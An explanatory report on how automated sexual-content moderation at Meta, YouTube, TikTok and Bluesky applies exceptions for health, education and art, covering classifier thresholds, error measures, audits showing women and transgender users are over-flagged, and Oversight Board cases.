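# Context exceptions for health, education and art in automated sexual-content moderation

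## How automated nudity moderation works and where exceptions enter

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform keeps up, restricts or takes down. Software now makes most of those decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. The Board is an independent panel of human-rights experts that reviews decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

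Both services ban most nudity but promise to allow some of it. A context exception is a rule that allows nudity or sexual subject matter because of its purpose or setting, such as medical, educational or artistic use. When an exception fails, users experience over-flagging, which means flagging, removing or restricting content that the platform's own rules allow.

Meta's policy counts an uncovered female nipple as nudity, in digital imagery as well as in photographs, but allows it in a health context, which includes content meant to "inform, discuss, or educate people about health-related issues". An illustrated guide to breast self-examination, with drawings that show the nipple and a caption about when to see a doctor, therefore fits both the ban and the exception. Whether it stays up depends on whether the moderation process detects the health context. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer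 Awareness Content* (2025) describes six guides of this kind that users posted to Facebook and Instagram in October and November 2024. Meta removed all six and restored them only after the Board raised them with the company.

### From upload to appeal

When the user uploads the guide, Meta can first compare it with images that people have already judged. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), software converts an image into a hash, a string of data that represents it, and checks the hash against a bank of stored hashes. Each bank serves one policy or one part of a policy. Meta can set a bank to delete matching images, cover them with a warning screen, or ignore them because reviewers have already found them harmless. An exception can apply at this stage, since one correct decision about the drawing then protects every later copy.

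A wrong decision spreads just as far. In the Colombian case, a reviewer had mistakenly added a political cartoon to a bank, and Meta's systems removed copies of it across the platform. Users appealed 215 of those removals and won 210 of the appeals, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. The successful appeals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had acted on it. Meta was not measuring its banks' accuracy for each policy, so it could not tell whether they worked worse for some policies than for others.

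A more basic limit of matching is that a hash of a picture contains nothing of the caption beneath it, so the same drawing gets the same treatment in a clinic's post and in a joke. Meta can also run banks over posts that are already on the platform, so a post that passes at upload can still be removed later. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* concerns an animated video that Meta removed nine years after a user posted it. In the Board's *Testicular Cancer Self-Check Infographics*, the delay was five years. The Board could not establish the reason for the delay in either case.

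If an image matches nothing in the banks, an NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier scores it for nudity or sexual content. Early versions calculated the proportion of skin-coloured pixels, so they tended to misjudge images of people in bikinis. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) traces the move from this method to neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. The output is still typically one number. Yahoo's notes on its open classifier say that a score below 0.2 means an image is probably safe and a score above 0.8 means it is very probably unsafe. Developers must decide how to handle the scores in between, and Yahoo advises them to choose a threshold using a test set that reflects their own definition of "safe".

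The threshold is the score at which the system acts. With s for the score and t for the threshold, the rule is to flag the post if s ≥ t. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, a paper from researchers at Facebook, derive the best t from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that missing a prohibited post is c times as bad as flagging an allowed one, and that a post has probability p of breaking the rules. Flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p, and leaving it up has an expected cost of c × p. The two are equal when

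p = 1 / (1 + c)

and it pays to flag everything above that point. If a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful flag, the threshold is 0.20. If a wrongful flag is ten times as bad as a miss, c is 0.1 and the threshold rises to 0.91. (This assumes that a score of 0.9 really does mean a 90% chance of a violation, which is not true of every classifier.) A platform that thought it especially harmful to lose health advice could therefore apply a higher threshold to posts that look like health advice.

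*How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that at Meta, one model scores a post and a separate system uses the score to determine whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. This separation makes it possible to add a context detector, another classifier that detects signs of an allowed setting and changes what happens to a flagged post. Meta added one for breast-cancer content in 2021. A newer approach, known as policy-as-prompt, gives a language model the post and the written rules to apply to it.

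Large models are too expensive to run on every video. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes TikTok's two-stage alternative. A cheap filter compares each new video with a bank of high-risk examples and excludes 97.5% of the traffic from further review. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text together, then judges the rest, giving a yes-or-no answer with a probability. This second stage could consider context, but the paper lists its inputs as the video's visual features and a prompt about the rule in question, so a caption could help only if someone added it to the prompt.

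If the guide goes to a human reviewer at Meta, it joins a queue of posts. According to *How review teams work*, reviewers sometimes get background information with a post, such as that a word with a history as a slur can also be a form of self-empowerment. A reviewer who reads the caption and knows the health rule can clear the guide at once. It is now less certain how often a person will review such posts, because Meta announced a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* in March 2026. Under this plan, AI takes over wherever it consistently outperforms the existing process in tests.

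If the platform removes the guide, the user receives a notice and can appeal. The appeal is the last chance to apply the exception and the only stage at which the user can explain the post's purpose directly. The Oversight Board wants platforms to explain the removal in the notice, disclose whether a person or a machine made the decision, and let users add context when they appeal. It also warns that accumulated violations can lead to posting limits or a disabled account, so an uncorrected mistake can affect more than the one post. Meta has declined to guarantee human review of every nudity appeal, saying that a person reviews them except when capacity runs short.

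### Why the exception is harder to automate than the ban

An image that shows a nipple usually doesn't show the reason for including it. That reason may lie in the caption, the account (a hospital, or a tattoo artist who works with cancer survivors), the audience, or the tradition a work belongs to. A classifier that receives only pixels can learn how medical drawings usually look, but inferring purpose from style is guesswork.

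*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters that have to follow changing policies, divides the relevant attributes of an image into triggers, which may call for a block, and exemptions, which can cancel or narrow one. A typical trigger is whether the subject is wearing a bikini or other swimwear, which anyone can tell by looking. A typical exemption is whether the image is "a recognized work of art", but that depends on art history and other people's opinions. The exemptions also apply only under some policies. The benchmark has seven policies for this category, including a family-safe standard, a medical and educational one, and one for a museum archive, so the correct answer for the same nude can change with the policy.

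Riccio and colleagues quote a dictionary that defines pornography by the intention to arouse, and they point out that some artists deliberately blur the line between art and pornography. A classifier can't fully determine intention from images, however much image data it has.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* states that the company removes sexual imagery by default to keep out non-consensual and underage material, and makes exceptions for nudity "when it is clear" that a post has a medical, educational, protest or similar purpose. An unclear purpose therefore counts against a post. This is fairly reasonable because context is easy to fake. Anyone can type "breast cancer awareness" under a pornographic photograph. A system that accepts every caption will protect more health educators but also let more prohibited material through.

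### Measuring the errors

Claims about fairer or more accurate moderation rest on a handful of measures, and much confusion comes from swapping one for another.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | allowed items wrongly flagged ÷ all allowed items |
| Recall, for prohibited material | prohibited items flagged ÷ all prohibited items |
| Enforcement precision | correct removals ÷ all removals |
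| Error gap | FPR of group A − FPR of group B |
| Error ratio | FPR of group A ÷ FPR of group B |

*Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (2017) gives the false positive rate for group a as P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), the probability that an allowed item from that group is flagged. Researchers compare groups by subtracting or dividing their rates, and *Through the Fairness Lens* (2023), a study of software that matches database records, describes both methods.

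Recall should be reported alongside the false positive rate, because a system can lower its false positive rate simply by flagging less of everything. Of the three public classifiers that Riccio and colleagues tested, the one that flagged the fewest artworks also caught only 72% of pornographic images, against about 95% for the other two. It flagged fewer artworks because it was more permissive overall, not because it recognised art better.

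Meta publishes its precision, which it estimates by having people relabel samples of the content it acted on, as Meta's *Precision* explains. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of the year, so roughly one Facebook removal in eleven was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that less than 0.1% of all content was removed incorrectly. The two figures are compatible because the second divides the mistakes by all content posted. Neither is specific to nudity. Precision can also rise without any reduction in wrongful removals. For example, a system that makes 900 correct removals and 100 wrong ones has a precision of 90%, but if it then catches 1,000 more prohibited posts, its precision rises to 95%.

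Comparisons between groups can mislead. In an invented example, two groups each post 10,000 allowed images, and the platform then introduces a fix.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, group A | 8% | 4% |
| FPR, group B | 4% | 1% |
| Wrongful flags, both groups | 1,200 | 500 |
| Error gap | 4 points | 3 points |
| Error ratio | 2 | 4 |

A platform could truthfully announce that wrongful flags fell by 58%, that both groups are better off, or that the gap between their error rates narrowed. A critic could reply, also truthfully, that group A was twice as likely as group B to lose an allowed image and is now four times as likely. Group A's share of all wrongful flags rose from two thirds to four fifths. "Improvement" may refer to any of the platform's three claims, but only the error gap and the error ratio are relevant to equality between the groups.

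Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, prove that when two groups' rates both fall, the gap between them can shrink while the ratio grows. This happens when the worse-off group's rate falls by more points but by a smaller proportion. In the example, group A's rate fell by 4 points, or half, and group B's fell by 3 points, or three quarters. For the ratio to fall too, the gap would have had to shrink by more than 3 points, but it shrank by 1. Their real-world example is infant mortality in the United States, where the gap between Black and White death rates nearly halved between 1950 and 1988 while the ratio rose from about 1.6 to 2.1. They advise looking at both measures, which seems right here too.

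Some researchers prefer not to compare groups by false positive rate. If group A posts more borderline images than group B, more of its allowed images will score close to the threshold, and its false positive rate can be higher even if the system treats the same image identically whoever posts it. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) concludes that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves evidence that one group faces an unfair risk of error. Bakalar and colleagues add that harmless posts such as "Happy birthday!" distort the rate by enlarging the denominator, so a group that posts many of them looks well treated. They prefer to check whether, among posts that score right at the threshold, the same share break the rules in each group.

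The objection is right that an error gap does not prove that a classifier applies a double standard. But the gap does show whose allowed posts are removed, which is the harm that context exceptions are supposed to prevent. Counting only images that show nudity largely removes the birthday problem.

### Three questions for any claimed improvement

To show that a mechanism for honouring exceptions is both more accurate and more equal, evaluators need to measure wrongful flags before and after the change, break the results down by group, and check how the change affected detection of prohibited material.

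The second question most often goes unanswered, partly because platforms lack the data. They may ask users for age and gender, but Bakalar and colleagues note that they rarely collect or infer race, religion or sexual orientation. Testing a single classifier is also not enough, because problems can arise from how the parts of a system interact.

Wang and colleagues ran a live comparison of TikTok's two-stage system on 12 kinds of violation. Precision rose by 19% and the volume of automatic actions by 41%, but the results were not broken down by user group. Whether wrongful removals increased or decreased depends on the initial precision. Assuming the 19% is a relative gain and there were 1,000 removals beforehand, mistakes would rise from 500 to about 570 if half of those removals were correct, but fall from 200 to about 70 if 80% were correct.

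Meta announced in March 2026 that, in early tests, its AI systems caught more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%. Meta gave no figures by group, so it is unclear whether the rate fell as much for women, LGBTQ users and health educators.

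## Which groups are over-flagged: the baseline measurements

Platforms publish little about whose posts they wrongly remove, so most of the evidence comes from outsiders. Some run classifiers on photographs they consider harmless and count the false alarms for each group. This gives false positive rates, but often for classifiers that anyone can download, which may differ from the ones platforms use. Others survey users about what platforms have removed. These surveys cover the whole moderation process, including human reviewers, but they don't give a false positive rate because nobody counts the allowed posts that stayed up.

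### Women and men in ordinary photographs

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tests three classifiers that developers have used to clean up image collections or block the output of image generators. NSFW-CNN is a conventional image network that scores a picture for five categories and flags it if the "porn" score exceeds 0.7. CLIP-classifier uses CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers. It passes an image's numbers to a small network trained on about 242,000 examples, also with a threshold of 0.7. CLIP-distance uses CLIP too but needs no training of its own. It flags an image if its numbers are too close to those for any of 17 undisclosed NSFW concepts.

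Leu and colleagues ran all three on 11,106 pictures from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), a collection gathered automatically from the web, and 11,628 from MSCOCO, a set of photographs with labelled objects. Annotators had recorded the perceived gender of the people in each picture. The researchers treated every image as safe, so every flag counts as a false positive.

| Classifier | Images | FPR, women | FPR, men | Error gap (points) | Error ratio |
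|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | GCC | 1.25% | 0.21% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| NSFW-CNN | MSCOCO | 0.83% | 0.24% | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| CLIP-classifier | GCC | 18.53% | 0.66% | 17.9 | 28 |
| CLIP-classifier | MSCOCO | 5.12% | 0.80% | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| CLIP-distance | GCC | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| CLIP-distance | MSCOCO | 1.25% | 1.24% | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Women have the higher rate in every row, but the disparity varies widely. On GCC, NSFW-CNN has a smaller error gap than CLIP-distance but a much larger error ratio, because it rarely flags anyone.

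The 18.53% may partly reflect the photographs in GCC rather than the classifier. GCC had the looser collection method, and the researchers think it may contain more images that resemble NSFW material, which would widen the gap if more of those images show women. But most of the flagged pictures of women showed them playing sports, eating or posing for the camera, and CLIP-classifier also flagged women over six times as often as men on MSCOCO.

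A control set of 11,685 pictures without people helps to separate two problems. CLIP-classifier flagged only one of these pictures, so its false alarms depend almost entirely on people being present. NSFW-CNN flagged 10 and CLIP-distance flagged 131. (The paper prints NSFW-CNN's control rate as 0.397%, but 10 out of 11,685 is 0.09%.)

CLIP-classifier and CLIP-distance use the same image encoder, so the encoder alone can't explain why one has a gap of 17.9 points on GCC and the other 1.4. The small added network, its training examples or the threshold must contribute, and a developer can change all of these. The test can't show which classifier is the better filter, because Leu and colleagues did not measure how much pornography each one misses. They lacked reliable test sets and had ethical concerns about downloading such material.

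To see what caused the false alarms, the researchers made heat maps of the pixels that most influenced each result. For the two CLIP systems they used RISE, which hides random parts of a picture and records how the prediction changes. CLIP-classifier's maps centred on the face in almost every picture. In one, a woman's face influenced the result most, although the man beside her was showing much more skin. NSFW-CNN's maps, made with Grad-CAM instead, often highlighted women's faces, hands and people eating. CLIP-distance also responded to women's faces, though less strongly, and to sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts. The classifiers flagged few men, and many of those had features associated with femininity or gender nonconformity.

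These maps are only examples, but they are consistent with the error rates. They also suggest that covering a nipple may not stop a classifier from flagging an image if it treats a feminine face as a sign of sexual content.

None of this measures context exceptions directly, because ordinary photographs, such as one of a woman eating lunch, don't need an exception. Researchers have also examined gender differences for paintings and in vision-language models, but Leu and colleagues provide the baseline for ordinary photographs.

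### Skin tone and age

Leu and colleagues found that all three classifiers falsely flagged images of lighter-skinned people more often than images of darker-skinned people, on both GCC and MSCOCO. On GCC, CLIP-classifier flagged 8.4% of images of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of images of darker-skinned people. On MSCOCO, the rates were 2.4% and 1.2%.

Each darker-skin rate is based on only about 1 to 20 flagged images, depending on the classifier and collection. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the largest difference. CLIP-classifier flagged about 20 of the 1,048 GCC images of darker-skinned people, but would have flagged about 88 at the lighter-skin rate. A difference in the photographs is a more plausible explanation. If the lighter-skinned group included a larger share of women, the gender disparity alone would raise its rate, but the paper does not break down skin tone by gender.

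This complicates the claim that NSFW classifiers are harsher on every disadvantaged group. It doesn't show that Black users fare better on platforms, because platforms also remove posts for their text and in response to user reports.

Age labels were available only for GCC. CLIP-classifier flagged 12.3% of images of people who looked 15 to 29, against 3.5% for those aged 30 to 64 and none of the 223 images of people over 64. NSFW-CNN and CLIP-distance flagged children under 15 most often, at 1.1% and 9.1%. Many of the flagged children were babies who were naked or wearing only nappies. Platforms may have good reasons to check such pictures, so some of these flags might not count as over-flagging in practice. The percentages here come from the paper's table. The paper's text swaps the results for the two CLIP systems.

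### Commercial classifiers

For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through image classifiers that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell to other businesses. One photograph, released by the US National Cancer Institute, showed a clinical breast examination, the kind of image a health exception is meant to protect. Microsoft's tool classified it as explicitly sexual with 82% confidence, Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity", and Google's gave it the top score for "raciness", meaning sexual suggestiveness. Microsoft's tool also classified a picture of a pregnant belly as sexually suggestive with 90% confidence.

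The most informative experiment changed one detail at a time. Gianluca Mauro, one of the journalists, posed bare-chested in long trousers, and Microsoft's tool gave the photo a raciness score below 22%. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra and was 99% when the bra was held beside him. The person was the same, so the garment almost certainly caused the increase. This matches the heat maps, which showed that signs of femininity influenced the result more than exposed skin did.

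The journalists also compared a photograph of two women in underwear with one of two men in underwear. Microsoft's tool scored the women's picture at 96% for raciness and the men's at 14%. When the journalists posted both on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, the women's picture got 8 views in an hour and the men's got 655. The view counts are weaker evidence, because the reach of a single pair of posts can differ for many reasons and LinkedIn did not confirm in its reply that it limits posts by raciness score.

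Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that the company's initial results "do not suggest" a disproportionately higher false positive rate for women. The article gives no figures to support this, and no false positive rate by gender for the journalists' own photographs. Both sides could be right, because a tool can make glaring mistakes on particular pictures of women and still have similar overall false positive rates for women and men. Settling the question would take a large, published set of comparable images and an agreed definition of "racy". Abeba Birhane, an expert on image datasets, told the Guardian that no single uncontested definition exists.

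A high score is also not a removal: Amazon said that its service simply returns labels for human moderators to evaluate.

### What health organisations report

For health educators, the most widely quoted numbers come from the Center for Intimacy Justice, a US advocacy group. It collected answers by March 2024 from 159 non-profits, businesses and content creators, and, as Context reports, published the results in February 2025. Femtech Insider lists the main findings:

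- 63% had unpaid posts removed on Meta's platforms, and 55% on TikTok.
- 84% of businesses and 76% of non-profits had advertisements rejected by Meta.
- 66% had advertisements rejected by Google.
- 64% had product listings removed by Amazon.

The 84% therefore applies only to the businesses among the 159 respondents. Femtech Insider's summary doesn't give the number of businesses, so the percentage can't be converted to a count. The figure also concerns advertisements, which are subject to additional platform rules. An advertisement for a vibrator may break those rules even if a post about sexual health would be allowed.

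The 63% is closer to the subject of context exceptions, but it is a share of respondents and not of posts. Suppose that a platform wrongly removes each allowed post with probability f, and that an organisation makes n allowed posts. If the removals are independent, the chance that it loses at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a false positive rate of 1%, a user has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful removal after 100 posts. The chance is the same after 1,000 posts at a rate of 0.1%, or after 10 posts at a rate of 9.5%. The survey figure is therefore compatible with error rates almost a hundredfold apart, even if every reported removal was a mistake.

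Selection is another problem, because organisations that have fought with Meta have more reason than others to answer a survey about censorship. In the Center's earlier survey, from 2022, all 60 participating companies said that Meta had rejected their advertisements, according to Coda Story. That result is more likely to reflect who took part than the whole industry. About half of the companies reported suspended accounts, but according to Marketing Brew (2022), that figure is based on 42 surveyed companies out of 60 studied. 김 (2026), in *'임신·자궁'이 민감한 단어?*, summarises BBC coverage of a newer survey by the campaign group CensHERship, in which 96% of nearly 200 respondents reported some restriction. That figure has the same selection problem, and it combines deleted posts with warning screens and suspected limits on reach.

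Frida, a maternal health company, supported the Center's 2025 research, and companies like it have a commercial interest in looser advertising rules.

These surveys are still useful for finding out what goes wrong. For example, the Eve Appeal, a British cancer charity, told the BBC that Instagram had removed an anatomical drawing of the vulva that the charity posted to explain vulval cancer. Feminism in India's *CIJ Report Shows How Tech Giants Systematically Remove Content About Women’s Health* describes two advertisements from the Center's report. Meta approved one for erectile dysfunction with the line "Get hard or your money back" and rejected one for treating urinary tract infections. That is good evidence of inconsistency, but measuring a difference in the treatment of men's and women's health advertisements would require a matched sample of advertisers.

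The right remedy depends partly on the reasons platforms give for removals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gathered nearly 100 submissions about abortion content. Buckley (2025) reports that Meta most often cited its rules against trading in pharmaceutical drugs, although most of the posts simply gave factual information. Even a perfect exception for medical nudity would not have prevented removals under those rules. In August 2026, the foundation was still reporting removals of posts about medication and abortion care (Pinsof and York, 2026, *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information*).

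### Removals reported by transgender, Black and conservative users

*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, by Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, reports a broader survey that avoids some of these problems because it recruited people whether or not they had lost a post. In autumn 2020, the survey asked 909 US adults whether a platform had taken down their content in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. It recruited extra transgender people, ethnic minorities and conservatives. Overall, 29% of participants said yes; the rate was 46% among transgender participants and 26% among cisgender ones. After adjustment for race, age, politics and other characteristics, transgender participants had 3.2 times the odds of reporting a removal.

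Conservatives also reported more removals than political moderates (34% against 25%). Black and white participants did not differ significantly in content removals, but 16% of Black participants had lost an account, compared with 10% of white participants. Women did not report significantly more content removals than men. The question covered every kind of post, including political arguments and supposed misinformation, so this result doesn't contradict the classifier tests.

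A removal may be correct even if the user disagrees with it. Haimson and colleagues therefore analysed written descriptions from 207 transgender, Black or conservative people who had lost content or an account, and compared them with platform rules where they could. For sexual content, separating incorrect removals from those that users disagreed with changes the findings considerably.

| Type of removal described | Transgender (66) | Conservative (70) | Black (100) |
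|---|---|---|---|
| Removed as adult, though within the rules | 14 (21%) | 2 (3%) | 8 (8%) |
| Adult content that broke the rules | 3 (5%) | 10 (14%) | 11 (11%) |

(Some participants belong to more than one group.)

Transgender participants mostly described losing material that the rules allowed. One lost a Tumblr selfie that showed their chest taped, and another lost an educational blog about genital surgery shared on Facebook, which explicitly allowed nudity in that context. Conservative participants more often described losing adult content that the rules prohibited, and 20% had lost posts that the researchers judged to be clear misinformation. Black participants' reports about nudity were more mixed. The removals distinctive to this group were of posts about racism and racial justice, which a better nudity classifier would not protect.

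The percentages in the table are shares of people who had already had something removed, not error rates. The researchers relied on participants' descriptions because they could not inspect the removed posts. They also disclosed that they are all politically liberal, which could have affected how they judged borderline cases. The gap between 14 transgender participants and 2 conservatives is large enough that a few disputed judgements would not reverse it, but it reflects how platforms worked in 2020.

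More recent evidence on LGBTQ users is less systematic. The *2025 Social Media Safety Index* (2025), by the US LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD, scores platforms on their policies and product features, not on their moderation errors. In November 2026, Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* cited a count by the advocacy group Repro Uncensored of more than fifty LGBTQ accounts suspended in a week, apparently without having broken any rules. GLAAD launched a petition over deleted accounts the same month, according to The Advocate's *GLAAD launches campaign urging Meta to stop censoring LGBTQ+ accounts* (2026). Showing a disparity would require suspension rates for both LGBTQ accounts and other accounts, which can't be calculated from Repro Uncensored's count alone.

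## Exceptions written into platform rules

The wording of a platform's rules determines which removals count as over-flagging, and platforms word their exceptions differently. Meta lists banned body parts and the settings in which it permits them. YouTube's exceptions depend on a video's purpose. Bluesky, a smaller social network, allows consensual adult content but labels it.

### Meta's list of settings

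Meta's *Adult nudity and sexual activity* is the standard for both Facebook and Instagram. Under this standard, Meta gives nudity one of four treatments.

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Removal for everyone | Photographs and digital images of genitals or female nipples, unless an exception applies |
| Adults only, with a warning label | Real-world art that focuses on nudity; nudity in the context of gender confirmation surgery, famine or war crimes |
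| Adults only | Near nudity, such as nudity hidden only by a digital overlay |
| Warning label only | Nudity in a health context, such as childbirth, self-examination for cancer or a mastectomy tattoo |

The standard also allows female nipples in images of breastfeeding and protest, and lists neither a label nor an age limit for these exceptions. Meta removes photographs and films of explicit sexual activity even when the context is medical, but lets adults see drawings of it, so a sex educator can show adults a diagram of intercourse but not a film.

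Some exceptions are hard for users to find. In June 2025, the Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* overturned Meta's decisions on three of four posts, ruling that Meta had wrongly removed two that showed Himba people of Namibia and wrongly left up a third. In *Ban on Showing Indigenous Nudity Disproportionately Limits Expression*, the Board objected that users can't easily access or predict Meta's ad hoc allowances. It asked Meta to publish an exception for bare-chested indigenous women, which only specialist teams would apply, to posts that ordinary reviewers had passed up to them. Meta was still "assessing feasibility" in June 2026, according to its *Oversight Board recommendations*.

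### YouTube's test of purpose

YouTube's *Nudity & Sexual Content Policy* bans images of genitals, breasts or buttocks, clothed or not, that are "meant for sexual gratification". Other nudity may stay up, sometimes for adults only. YouTube considers several factors when deciding between removal and an age limit, including whether the body part is the focal point, how the person is posing, whether the language is lewd, and how long the nudity lasts.

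YouTube may also allow sexual content whose primary purpose is educational, documentary, scientific or artistic, provided that it isn't gratuitous. YouTube gives the example of a documentary on breast cancer that shows bare breasts. Clips from the same documentary would break the rules if they were posted to gratify viewers.

According to its guide to these exceptions, YouTube first checks whether a video breaks a rule and, if it does, whether the video has enough context to excuse it. Useful context includes basic facts about who appears, what is happening and why. This context should be in the footage, audio, title or description, because YouTube may disregard comments, tags and channel descriptions. A hospital therefore can't rely on its channel page to explain a video, and even a full explanation doesn't guarantee an exception.

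The wording of these exceptions keeps changing. Naidu (2025), in *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*, reports that YouTube added public-interest material, such as parliamentary proceedings, in December 2025. In a version of the guide archived in April 2026, YouTube said that its "content reviewers" made the assessment and that it might allow nudity in sex education. The July 2026 version omits both details. Sex education can still qualify under the general educational exception, but educators no longer have a specific line about it to quote in an appeal.

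Meta's approach is easier to predict, because a user can look for a particular body part and setting in the list. However, somebody has to add each new setting. YouTube's approach covers cases that nobody anticipated, but it requires a judgement about purpose in every case.

### Labels instead of removal

Bluesky sends every uploaded image and video to an outside company, Hive, and converts the results into labels such as "adult", "suggestive" and "nudity". Bluesky (2026) reports 14.2 million labels for adult content in 2025, compared with fewer than 2,000 takedowns.

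A label's effect depends on its definition. AT Protocol's *Labels*, part of the documentation for the system Bluesky runs on, explains that only adults who have switched on adult content can open an image labelled "porn" or "sexual". The "nudity" label has no age limit, and apps ignore it unless the user asks for a warning. A nude painting is therefore visible to everyone by default if it is labelled "nudity", but not if it is labelled "porn".

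Labelling makes mistakes less damaging but not necessarily rarer. A user whose post is mislabelled keeps the post and the account, but a breast self-examination guide marked as pornography would still be hidden from all teenagers and any adults who haven't opted in.

Moderators applied 18% of Bluesky's "nudity" labels by hand, compared with 1% of its "adult" labels. Perhaps the software is worse at recognising nudity that isn't sexual, or moderators use the milder label to correct the software. Most appeals to Bluesky in 2025 contested automated labels on posts, but the company's account of them gives no success rate, so the share of wrong labels is unknown.

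### What software can check

These rules combine tests of very different difficulty.

| Test | What software can check | What it has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Body part | Whether a nipple or genitals are visible | Whether a nipple is "female" |
| Medium | Whether the image looks like a photograph, painting or cartoon | Whether the artwork exists outside a computer |
| Stated purpose | Whether the caption mentions cancer, protest or an exhibition | Whether the caption is sincere |
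| Subject | How the person looks | Gender identity, medical history and consent |
| Age of the audience | The age recorded for the viewer's account | Whether that age is correct |

The viewer's age is the easiest test to apply because the platform doesn't have to analyze the image. The platform can check age after the other tests, and a mistake about one viewer's age doesn't affect other viewers.

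Meta's categories make an image's medium harder to judge than it might seem. Meta treats digital imagery like photography, even if it isn't realistic, and reserves its art exception for "real-world art". Suppose one artist paints a nude on a tablet and another paints a similar one on canvas and photographs it up close. The two files could look almost identical, but Meta's rules ban the first and allow adults to see the second.

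The body-part test implicitly requires a judgement about whether the person is female. Software can find a nipple, but to decide whether it is female, it has to rely on the face, the shape of the chest or the caption. Leu and colleagues' heat maps centred on faces, which suggests that a classifier might use the face.

Purpose and subject are the tests that most context exceptions depend on, and a false caption can defeat both.

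### Three posts under Meta's rules

Meta's standard specifically allows photographs of a nipple tattooed on a woman's reconstructed breast, with a warning label. According to the standard's introduction, Meta sometimes adds an age limit to photos of mastectomy scars. Under Meta's internal guidance in 2023, the scar did not need to be visible. The more a tattoo looks like a real nipple, the more the exception depends on the caption. Even clear captions don't always prevent wrongful removal. The Oversight Board found that Meta had wrongly removed five posts about mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos in autumn 2024.

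Meta's examples of real-world art are photographs of paintings and sculptures. A studio photograph of a nude woman with visible nipples, even if made as art, shows a real person, so on the most natural reading Meta removes it, regardless of the photographer's reputation. If a painter copied the photograph in oils and posted a picture of the canvas, adults could see it behind a label. The rule is less clear for a framed print of the photograph on a gallery wall, because Meta's list of examples ends in "etc." On YouTube, a video of the photograph might qualify as artistic.

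A transgender person's bare chest has no single answer. Meta's public text restricts "female nipples" without explaining whether that refers to a person's body, birth sex or identity. The internal guidance that the Oversight Board quoted in 2023 gave these results:

- Reviewers should allow nipples in an explicitly female-to-male transgender, non-binary or gender-neutral context, whatever the size or shape of the breast.
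- They should remove images of a transgender woman's nipples after breast augmentation, unless scarring over the nipple is present.
- If the context is unclear and the person "presents as female", they should apply the rules for women.

Meta's current public rule also limits female nipples in the context of gender confirmation surgery to adults, with a label. This is stricter than the rule for mastectomy tattoos, which teenagers may be able to see. In January 2023, the public rule listed both, along with breast-cancer awareness, as examples of a health context. Because the difference is now written into the rule, even a perfectly accurate classifier would reproduce it.

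### The bare-chested couple

The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) concerns two Instagram posts by a US couple who identify as transgender and non-binary. In the first, from 2021, both were bare-chested with tape over their nipples. In the second, from 2022, one was clothed and the other covered their nipples with their hands. The captions discussed transgender healthcare and said that one partner would soon have top surgery, an operation to create a flatter chest. The couple were raising money for it because they had struggled to get insurance cover.

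Meta's software rated the 2021 post as unlikely to break the rules. Three users reported it and human reviewers cleared it, but another reviewer removed it after a fourth report. Software flagged the 2022 post twice, and reviewers cleared it both times. Meta automatically closed two user reports about the post without review. Then software flagged it a third time, and a reviewer removed it. At least two of the automated flags came from nudity classifiers, although neither post showed a nipple.

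Repeated review made a wrongful removal more likely, because one decision to remove the post was enough to take it down, while a decision to keep it up did not prevent further reviews. If each review has a 10% chance of wrongly removing a post, four independent reviews have a 34% chance of doing so. The Board noted that malicious users can exploit this by repeatedly reporting posts from marginalised groups.

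The reviewers removed both posts under the sexual solicitation rule, which is separate from the nudity rule, so exceptions for nudity did not protect them. Meta's public standard for solicitation required an offer or request for something sexual, together with a suggestive element. Under the much broader internal guidance, a link to a subscription site could count as an offer, and breasts covered by hands or objects counted as a suggestive pose. The couple complied with the nudity rule by covering their nipples, but doing so met one of the criteria for solicitation.

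Human reviewers at Meta also rejected the couple's appeals. Meta called the removals errors and restored the posts only after the Board selected the cases. It added that the nudity rule would have allowed the posts even if the nipples had been uncovered, because the captions made the non-binary context explicit.

The Board's main objection was that the nudity rule depends on sex and gender. A reviewer has to judge quickly whether a nipple is female, whether the person is transgender or non-binary, whether surgery is planned or complete, and sometimes what kind of scar is visible. Meta's guidance included at least 18 additional factors about nipples and their exceptions. The Board pointed out that the same picture could be banned if a cisgender woman posted it and allowed if the person posting it identified as non-binary. The Board considered the rule unworkable and found that it restricted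 women and LGBTQ users more heavily.

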